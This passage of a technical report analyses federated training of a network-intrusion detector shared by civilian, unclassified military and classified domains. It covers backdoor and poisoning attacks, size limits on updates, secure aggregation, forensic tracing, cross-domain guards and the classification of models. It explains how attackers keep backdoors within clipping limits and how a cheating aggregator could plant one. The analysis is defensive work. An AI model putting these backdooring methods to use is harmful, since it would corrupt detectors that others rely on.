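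Backdoors for rare images still worked. With one attacker in every round, they reached 50% success after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and after 500 rounds on photographs. Attackers could also make common images rare by adding an artificial pattern. An intruder could make network traffic rare in a similar way, by using an unusual combination of port, timing and file name.

The limit also helped less when attackers controlled more of the participants. On handwritten digits, even the backdoor for common images succeeded more than half the time when attackers controlled 27% of the participants in each round. On photographs, attackers needed 50% to succeed that often. One compromised domain among three is 33%. Lycklama and colleagues find the overall results encouraging because an attacker is unlikely to be selected round after round from a large pool of phones, but a government domain takes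 part in every round.

Limits on update size are still worth having. They leave an attacker who controls the training software with roughly the power of one who can only corrupt the training data, and attacks through the data take longer.

The limit is hard to choose when there are only three domains. Lycklama and colleagues suggest having participants report the lengths of their updates and setting the limit at 1.5 times the median. If the lengths are 4, 7 and 1, the limit is 6, and the unclassified military network has to shrink its honest update of length 7. A compromised civilian agency could report 1,000 instead of 4, which would raise the median to 7 and the limit to 10.5. Lycklama and colleagues think reporting lengths harms privacy only marginally, but a sudden increase in the length a classified network reports could suggest that it had just learned about a new attack. A limit agreed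 in advance would prevent both the manipulation and the leak, but it might be too loose in later rounds because honest updates usually shrink as training progresses.

### Splitting an update between servers

Checks become cheaper if each domain divides its update between two servers that don't collude. Calculating modulo 100, the domains might split their changes like this:

| Domain | Change | Server A receives | Server B receives |
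|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency | 4 | 61 | 43 |
| Unclassified military network | 7 | 25 | 82 |
| Classified military network | 1 | 90 | 11 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 12 | 76 | 36 |

Each server receives only random-looking numbers, but the servers' totals add up to 112, which wraps around to 12. To let the servers check the size of each change, a domain can also split the change's binary digits between them. A digit $b$ is valid only if $b^2 - b = 0$. The servers calculate this expression on their shares, using shared random numbers, and reveal only whether the result is zero. Prio introduced checks of this general kind for collecting statistics, and ELSA applies two-server checking to federated training.

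Lycklama and colleagues report that companies have had trouble finding an independent second server, even when they approached non-profits. Separate security domains already have separate authorities, so a civilian agency and a military command could each run one. But Su, Bangalore and colleagues point out in *SCIF* that when a server is malicious, Prio, ELSA and similar protocols mainly guarantee privacy, not valid inputs. An intruder who controls both the civilian agency's training system and its server might therefore get an oversized update accepted. It would be safer for organisations that contribute no updates to run the servers.

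In EIFFeL, participants distribute their updates among themselves as shares and check one another's updates without special servers. They can enforce any rule that they can write as a calculation on a single update, not only a size limit. Ma and colleagues reject EIFFeL for phones because each participant's work grows with the square of the number of participants, but this hardly matters with three domains. The harder problem is finding a rule that distinguishes a backdoored update from an honest one.

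### When a check fails

Systems differ in how they respond to cheating. RoFL discards an update whose size proof fails, but abandons the round if the masks don't cancel. Armadillo identifies cheaters, removes their updates and completes the sum in three exchanges. Ma and colleagues estimate that the comparable version of ACORN usually needs 9 to 13 exchanges with 500 to 2,000 participants.

Removing a cheater is useful among thousands of phones, but among three domains it exposes the other two updates, just as a dropout does, so the domains should cancel the round instead. An intruder could then block training by repeatedly sending invalid proofs, but each failed size proof can be traced to its sender, so the other domains would know which domain to investigate.

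Armadillo wouldn't work for three domains in any case. It relies on a committee of 512 participants to help decrypt the sum, and it can tolerate dishonest members only if they make up less than a third of the committee, so a committee of three could tolerate none. The straight-line secret sharing described earlier shows why. If one of three shares is false, the points don't line up, but any of them could be the false one. With a fourth share, the three correct points lie on one line, so the false one can be identified.

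The check can also weaken secrecy. In Armadillo, a committee member that receives an inconsistent share complains by revealing how to decrypt it. A tampering aggregator could pair an honest participant's share with the wrong commitment to provoke a complaint that exposes the share. Armadillo therefore assumes an honest-but-curious aggregator.

Ma and colleagues also question the claim that RoFL and one version of ACORN protect updates from a tampering aggregator. The usual security proof lets the simulator choose some hidden values after it learns which participants have dropped out, but a commitment fixes those values earlier. Neither system has a formal proof that overcomes this problem. They don't conclude that such protection is impossible, but a federation shouldn't assume that the original secrecy guarantee still holds after it adds size checks.

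### Schemes that promise both

Any scheme meant to combine robustness with encryption has to specify which data the aggregator can read when it compares updates. The threat-intelligence framework by Rahmati and Rahmati is inconsistent on this point. It gives each participant a reputation score based on the length of its update and on how closely the update's direction matches a trimmed mean of all the updates. The server then gives less weight to participants with low scores. Yet the server receives only masked updates and recovers only their sum.

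The server can't calculate the scores from that sum, and it can't reduce one participant's share of the sum after computing it. The reputation system needs the server to read individual updates, which the masks are meant to prevent. The article doesn't resolve this conflict, so its results on resisting attackers are not evidence that the two protections work together.

To repair this, each domain could multiply its own update by an assigned weight before masking it. However, a tampering aggregator could then assign weights of 0, 0 and 1 and read the third domain's update from the sum.

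*Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) describes a more coherent design. The server trains a reference model on its own clean data. Each participant then proves that its model is close to the reference in both distance and direction. The server receives the proof but not the model, so the comparison itself doesn't reveal the model.

However, like FLTrust and RepGuard, the design depends on trusted records that represent every network. A classified network that has trained its model on an unfamiliar attack may also fail the test because that model differs from the reference. An attacker who knows the permitted distance can train a backdoor that stays within it, as with clipping.

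Even if the comparison were perfectly encrypted, publishing the median would reveal more than publishing a sum, because the median of three values is always one domain's exact change. For changes of 4, 7 and 1, the median is 4, which is the civilian agency's value. If the three domains' updates vary equally, about two thirds of the published values that each domain sees would be another domain's exact change.

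### Finding the domain responsible

If the shared detector starts to miss an intruder's traffic, investigators need to trace the update responsible, partly because the domain that sent it may still be compromised. Encrypted aggregation gives them only the sum of the domains' updates, which doesn't show which domain sent it.

Withanage and colleagues treat this as a conflict between privacy and auditability. Forensic records must withstand challenges from other parties, sometimes long after the original analysis, so a log that satisfies only the system's operator isn't enough. They argue that the conflict arises only at the layers that need privacy protection, and leave solving it to separate work. Their prototype logs the agency, the round, the number of training examples and a hash of each update, but uses no encryption.

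Existing investigative tools don't solve this problem. Withanage and colleagues describe FedDebug, which looks for faulty participants by comparing how their models respond to test inputs, and TraceFL, which estimates which participants contributed to a particular prediction. Both seem to need information about individual participants' models that encrypted aggregation would hide.

One compromise is to keep sealed updates and open them only by joint decision. RoFL's commitments could serve as the seals. If the civilian agency reveals a change of 22 and its mask of 85, anyone can recompute $g^{22}h^{85}$ and compare it with the stored commitment, so the agency can't substitute a harmless update afterwards.

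A compromised agency may refuse to open its commitments, or the intruder may have deleted the necessary records. With three domains, the other two can still work out the agency's change. They open their own changes of 7 and 1 and subtract them from the sum of 30, which leaves 22. This relies on the same weakness that lets two domains expose a third, and it works only if the two have kept their own updates.

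In a larger federation, each domain could store an encrypted copy of its update and split the key among the others. It would also have to prove that the copy matches the update in the sum. In a federation of five, requiring all four other domains to agree to open the copy would give them no new power, because together they can already work out the fifth's update by subtracting their own from the sum. Requiring only three would make investigations easier but would also let three colluding domains read updates that they otherwise couldn't.

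Ma and colleagues warn that someone who steals a long-lived decryption key can read old messages the aggregator has kept, and they recommend replacing keys and erasing the old ones. A federation that deletes its encrypted updates after a month limits this risk, but it can't trace a backdoor that analysts discover after six months.

Investigators who open an update can see what a domain sent but not why. The domain may have trained correctly on logs that an intruder had filled with misleading activity, so investigators would still need its logs and training records. They should also recompute the shared model from the opened updates, because *When the Aggregator Cheats* shows that an aggregator can add a backdoor after combining honest updates. If the recomputed model differs from the one the domains received, investigators should suspect the aggregator.

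### Testing and rollback

The domains can reduce their dependence on later investigations by testing every new model before they use it. Each could keep a set of attacks out of training and check whether the new model still detects them. A classified network could do this privately and report only whether the model passed. It could also look for events that the previous model labeled malicious and the new one labels benign, since a backdoor would produce this change if the test data contained its trigger.

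That condition is the main limitation, because the attacker chooses the trigger and the defenders don't know it. Varying the ports, timing and file names in the test attacks would improve their chances of finding it, but a model that passes might still contain a backdoor.

If a test fails, the domains need an earlier model to return to. RoFL includes a short rollback. The server starts the next round before it has finished checking the previous round's proofs, and resets the model if any proof is invalid. It unmasks the new updates only after the checks are complete, because a malicious model could have made those updates reveal training data. This overlap cut the time per round in two tests, but separate domains have little reason to hurry and could wait for the checks to finish.

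A backdoor that goes unnoticed for several rounds is harder to remove. Subtracting the bad update isn't enough, because every later update started from the poisoned model. Further honest training may not remove it either. In Lycklama and colleagues' experiments without a limit on update size, a backdoor for common images almost disappeared within a few rounds, but one for rare handwritten digits lasted at least 200. The domains should therefore restore a signed copy of the model from before the first suspect update and repeat the later rounds. If local training takes about 40 minutes per round, as it did for Li and colleagues, repeating all eight rounds would take five to six hours, plus any time needed to approve the transfers.

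The compromised domain can't take part until its operators have removed the intruder. Training without it would expose the other two domains' updates to each other, so those two may prefer to use the restored model or their own local detectors until the third can return.

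## What may cross from one security domain to another

To train a detector together, domains pass keys, updates and models to each other, sometimes several times a round. When one of the domains is classified, official rules determine which of these messages may pass. Information can generally move up to a more highly classified network, but it may move down only after an authorized review. Guards also have to inspect what passes, which is hard with masked updates because they look like random numbers.

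These rules limit where the aggregator can be and which domains can receive the shared detector. No known public rule in the United States settles whether a detector trained on classified logs is itself classified, so the officials responsible for those logs would have to decide.

### Moving up and moving down

Moving an unclassified file to a classified network usually exposes no secrets, because the people there have clearance for more sensitive material. Moving a file the other way could reveal secrets to people without clearance. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on such transfers in May 2026. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, a good design prevents unauthorised flows, for example from a classified to an unclassified network, and allows authorised ones.

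A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A typical optical diode has a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, with nothing to carry a signal back. Even an intruder who controls the computers on both sides can't reverse the flow. The sender never gets a reply, so it can't confirm that a message arrived.

A cross-domain guard can allow traffic both ways but inspects it first. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) uses the broader term "cross domain solution" for a system that securely connects networks with different security policies and levels of trust. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) stresses that such a solution is more than a single appliance between two networks, and asks designers to consider the risks in the whole data flow.

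The most detailed public rules are in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026). They require a cross domain solution wherever a SECRET or TOP SECRET network connects to another domain. The solution must have separate upward and downward paths, with independent security functions. At each network layer, it ends the incoming connection and starts a new one. This would break SSH tunnels like those that linked the three nuclear weapons laboratories' machines, so a federation would probably have to send each update as a complete file.

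Files moving up into the classified network also need checking, because they could carry malicious code. Automatic checks scan for viruses and inspect file formats, keywords and classification markings, and a person reviews anything suspicious. A poisoned update would probably pass the automatic checks, since it is a correctly formatted list of numbers.

### What a guard can learn from a masked update

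The Australian Signals Directorate requires gateways to block files they can't inspect. Encrypted files must be decrypted for checking because they could hide malicious code or data too highly classified to pass.

In the earlier example, the classified network's change of 1 becomes 26 after masking. A guard that receives the 26 can't determine whether the change was 1 or 50, or whether the number is part of a stolen document. It can check that the file contains 185,189 numbers in the permitted range, but encrypted text can have the same format. A masked update for Emanuello and Golczynski's detector is about 417 kilobytes, enough to hold a long report. Replacing the whole update with a document would ruin that round's sum, but the other domains would notice only after the document had left.

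The proofs of update size described earlier would let a guard confirm that each encrypted update is within a size limit, but an insider could still encode text in updates that stay within it.

It would be better to inspect the update before masking it. Under a similar suggestion in the Australian rules, a dedicated system can decrypt confidential files in a secure environment to check them. A release station inside the classified network could check the unmasked change of 1, add the masks and sign the result, 26. The guard would then verify the signature. No other domain would see the unmasked update, but the officials responsible for the guard would have to accept the earlier inspection in place of their own.

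The guard also couldn't strip hidden content from the file, as guards do with documents. If it rounded 26 to 30 to remove hidden text, the sum would become 16 instead of 12, and the signature would no longer match.

Even an unmasked update is hard to review. A keyword search won't find a user name in a list of weights. Software could check which rows of the embedding table have changed and reject any update that affects a term outside an agreed public list. But nobody can look at the remaining numbers and reliably say what they reveal about the logs.

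### Three places for the aggregator

The civilian agency and the unclassified military network are at the same classification level, so the strictest rules apply only at the boundary with the classified network. The table shows what happens to each message in a round. It omits the new model because that becomes the starting model for the next round.

| Message | Aggregator in the classified network | Aggregator in the civilian agency | One aggregator per level |
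|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Down, after review | Up | Stays at its own level |
| Keys for the masks | Stay at the unclassified level | Up and down | Stay at their own level |
| Unclassified domains' masked updates | Up | Stay at the unclassified level | Stay at the unclassified level |
| Classified network's update | Stays inside | Down, masked | Stays inside unless a reviewer releases it |
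| Sum of the updates | Stays in the classified network | Appears at the unclassified level | The unclassified sum goes up |

If the aggregator runs inside the classified network, that network's own update needs no mask, so only the other two domains mask theirs. One adds their shared mask of 30 and the other subtracts it, modulo 100, so they send 34 and 77 instead of 4 and 7. The aggregator sums these to get 11 modulo 100, then adds the classified network's 1 to get 12. Both messages can travel up through a diode. If either is lost, the round fails, because the aggregator can't send a request back down through the diode for help removing the mask.

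The unclassified domains get the new model only if someone reviews and releases it. Without that model, they can't start the next round from the same point as the classified network. They could keep training a model between themselves and send it up to the classified network, but only that network would gain from the third domain's logs.

If information may flow up to the classified network, the unclassified domains could send their logs there for training in one place, which usually produces a better detector. Federated training is worthwhile here only if the volume of data, the law or the civilian agency's wish to control its own logs prevents the logs from being pooled.

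Operation is simpler if the aggregator sits in the civilian agency, because every domain can receive the new model. But the classified network has to send a masked update down in every round. That update's secrecy depends entirely on the masking protocol, including the keys, the software and the other domains' refusal to collude. The civilian agency could store the masked update and unmask it years later if someone broke the key agreement.

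The masks also don't stop information from reaching the lower level, because the sum of 12 appears there as soon as the aggregator adds the updates. Nobody in the classified network can review that sum first, so the network's officials would have to approve in advance whatever the sums from all the rounds might reveal.

Each level has its own aggregator. The unclassified aggregator averages the changes of 4 and 7, so a weight of 10 becomes 15.5 in the unclassified model. It sends their sum, 11, up to the classified aggregator, which adds the classified domain's change of 1 and divides by three, so the same weight becomes 14 in the classified model. The classified network therefore learns from all three domains without releasing anything. A reviewed gate can let a classified contribution down into the unclassified model, perhaps once a quarter instead of every round.

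With only one classified network, that network's own update passes the gate, and masking can't hide it. Several classified networks could mask their updates from one another and release only the sum. At the unclassified level, two participants can likewise always work out each other's updates, so this arrangement would work better with more civilian agencies.

Under Australian rules, a gateway takes on the highest classification of the networks it connects, and administrators from the higher domain or an agreed third party manage any shared components. Officials might well apply the same reasoning to an aggregator, although it isn't a gateway.

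### The Federated Forensics experiment

The closest published test of a reviewed gate is the Federated Forensics prototype by Withanage and colleagues. It has three layers: police agencies, a regional aggregator for each jurisdiction, and a national aggregator. Each agency trains separate updates on restricted and unrestricted data and labels each update. The regional gate uses the labels to pass only unrestricted updates to the national model. If an agency mixed the two kinds of data in one update, the whole update would count as restricted.

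The region that withheld updates then averages the national model with the model built from its own restricted updates, giving each equal weight. Weighting them by the amount of data would have let the national model, which was not trained on the restricted data, outweigh the regional one. The regional aggregator records each exclusion but doesn't report it to the national level, since even the fact that updates were excluded could reveal a sensitive investigation.

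Withanage and colleagues simulated four agencies in two regions, using a public collection of Windows malware called BODMAS. They trained a model to assign each sample to one of eight malware families. Two families were restricted. Only the two agencies in the first region had samples from these families, and those samples made up a quarter of the two agencies' data. They ran the experiment five times, with different training and test samples each time, and each run had five rounds.

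The gate blocked all 50 restricted updates and passed all 100 unrestricted ones. At the two agencies with restricted data, accuracy on the restricted families was 93.0% with the gate. It was 0% when they left that data out of an ordinary federation, and 97.4% when everyone ignored the restriction, which is 4.4 percentage points higher than with the gate.

The table shows F1 scores averaged over malware families, including scores for agencies that trained alone. "First region" means the two agencies with restricted data.

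| Training | First region, restricted families | First region, all its families | Second region, restricted families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agency alone | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0 |
| One federation, restriction ignored | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| One federation, restricted data left out | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Regional gate | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0 |

A model can't name a family missing from its training data, so the rise from 0% to 93.0% is less impressive than it sounds. The agencies in the first region did slightly better training alone than with the gate. Those in the second region gained almost nothing from training together, probably because every agency already had samples of the six unrestricted families. The experiment therefore shows that a gate can recover most of what an agency loses by leaving out restricted data, but it doesn't show that joining improves detection.

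The gate may also let some restricted information through indirectly. After the first round, agencies in the first region start training from a model that includes restricted information, and their unrestricted updates may carry traces of it. The second region's models detected none of the restricted families, but that doesn't prove their weights contain no such traces. A classified network could avoid this by using the unclassified model (weight 15.5 in the example), not its own (weight 14), to compute anything it might release.

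Withanage and colleagues acknowledge other limits besides the use of a single computer, the assumption that agencies are honest and the lack of encryption. The gate can't detect a false label. The researchers chose which families to restrict. They also scaled the data using statistics from all the agencies together, which a real federation couldn't do. The model never had to recognise harmless files, so the test didn't measure false alarms.

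The rules in the example come from European and German police law, which restricts how agencies use case material across jurisdictions. Classification rules restrict information whose release could damage national security. The prototype can enforce a decision made under either set of rules once an official has made it, but the hard part for a classified network is deciding which updates are safe to release.

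### Whether the model is classified

In the United States, a small number of senior officials, called original classification authorities, decide which information needs protection and record their decisions in classification guides. People who use that information in new material apply the same protection, which is called derivative classification. According to training slides from the National Academies, they should mark the new material at the highest level of classified information it contains.

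It is hard to say what a model "contains". If a row of the embedding table changes only when a secret user name appears in the logs, that row plausibly contains the name. It is much less clear that the average weight for a common Windows program contains anything from the classified network, even though classified logs helped set it.

The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) doesn't appear to settle how to classify a model, but its treatment of hardware is a useful comparison. Officials may classify a piece of hardware if someone could exploit it to reveal classified information, but it doesn't need classification merely because it belongs to a classified project. By the same reasoning, a model's classification would depend on what someone could extract from it, and attackers can extract information even from finished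 models.

The manual also gives reasons to classify a detector that leaks nothing about its training logs. Intelligence agencies normally classify US cyber capabilities and classified-system configurations that reveal exploitable weaknesses. Someone with a copy of a detector can search for attacks it misses, and noise added during training doesn't hide them.

Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something sensitive, so even a model trained only on unclassified logs could need review. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) tells AI teams to discuss this risk with classification authorities and data owners, but it "does not delve into classification differences", except to refer users of the most tightly controlled intelligence to existing policies.

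Other public statements favour treating the model as classified. Joint guidance from the NSA and its partners generally ties the classification of an AI system's output to that of its input, but it doesn't specifically address federated updates. *Securing Sensitive AI*, from the contractor Everforth ECS, goes further and asserts that models inherit the classification of their training data, but this is only the company's opinion.

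The civilian agency couldn't settle the question by declaring the model unclassified. Under the Department of Defense manual, the official who approves a classification guide must normally be responsible for the information it covers. Federal classification rules in the Code of Federal Regulations also cover any executive-branch body that comes to possess classified information. A civilian agency that received a classified detector would therefore need a suitable network and cleared staff to use it.

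Each training round produces a new model, so a classification guide for a federation would have to cover models that don't exist yet. The guide could set conditions for release, such as a public vocabulary, a minimum number of classified participants and tests for leakage. Officials would still have to judge whether those conditions were strict enough.

### Recent practice with classified data

Until recently, the Pentagon's usual approach was to let AI models read classified data without training on it. *These startups are racing to make AI safe...* (German, 2026) describes systems that keep secrets in separate libraries. When an analyst asks a question, the system retrieves only documents that the analyst may see and gives them to a language model, which doesn't retain them. If the model had trained on every document, one analyst might be able to extract secrets meant for another.

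A detector could similarly use a shared model trained only on unclassified logs. The classified network would then check the model's output against a private list of indicators and rules. This would protect the list, but the unclassified domains would get no information about attacks seen only on the classified network.

In early 2026 the Pentagon was planning to go further and let companies train separate military versions of their models in secure, accredited data centres, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The department would own the data and would first test the models on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the original report's warning that secrets could become embedded in the models. Neither account describes a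 procedure for releasing the models to unclassified networks.

The memorandum between the three nuclear weapons laboratories provides a precedent for transferring weights, but among institutions that all work for one agency.

AI may soon help with classification decisions. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an October memo ordered a small trial within six months. The trial will use an Air Force system called ACME, which could eventually become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. Hundreds of officials now make these decisions, often with outdated tools, and the Air Force has reported high error rates and frequent over-classification.

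Faster decisions would help a federation that needs approval for a new model every few weeks, but nothing in the report suggests that ACME can judge what a set of weights reveals. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher, also told Lawrence that faster declassification could make it easier for adversaries to work out secrets by combining separately released pieces. Successive models are an especially clear example, because subtracting one from the next gives the average update for that round, so reviewers would need to consider all released versions together.

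### Approved encryption and unapproved aggregation

Government approval of an encryption algorithm for classified traffic doesn't cover everything built with it, so a supplier's aggregation library isn't approved just because it uses approved algorithms. An older edition of the Australian Signals Directorate's security manual lists approved algorithms separately from approved protocols. The protocols in its contents list are TLS, SSH, S/MIME and IPsec, which protect connections or messages but don't add encrypted model updates together.

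A masking protocol can fail without anyone breaking AES. This can happen if a domain reuses its masks, or if the software has no private masks and the aggregator falsely reports that a domain has dropped out.

Encrypted aggregation also has a different purpose from the usual encryption of classified traffic, which normally protects a message between two places that are both allowed to read it, such as two classified sites connected across a public network. In a federation with an unclassified aggregator, the recipients aren't cleared for the classified network's update but are meant to learn a sum that includes it. Approval to encrypt the message in transit doesn't authorize them to receive that sum.

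The library would also need approval as part of a complete system. The Department of Defense guide requires security assessment and authorization for all the department's AI systems, including the infrastructure that hosts a model. For a federation, assessors would need to examine how the software checks keys, handles missing messages and erases old masks. They would also need to examine the guard and the release station, because a mistake in either could send an unmasked update to the wrong network.
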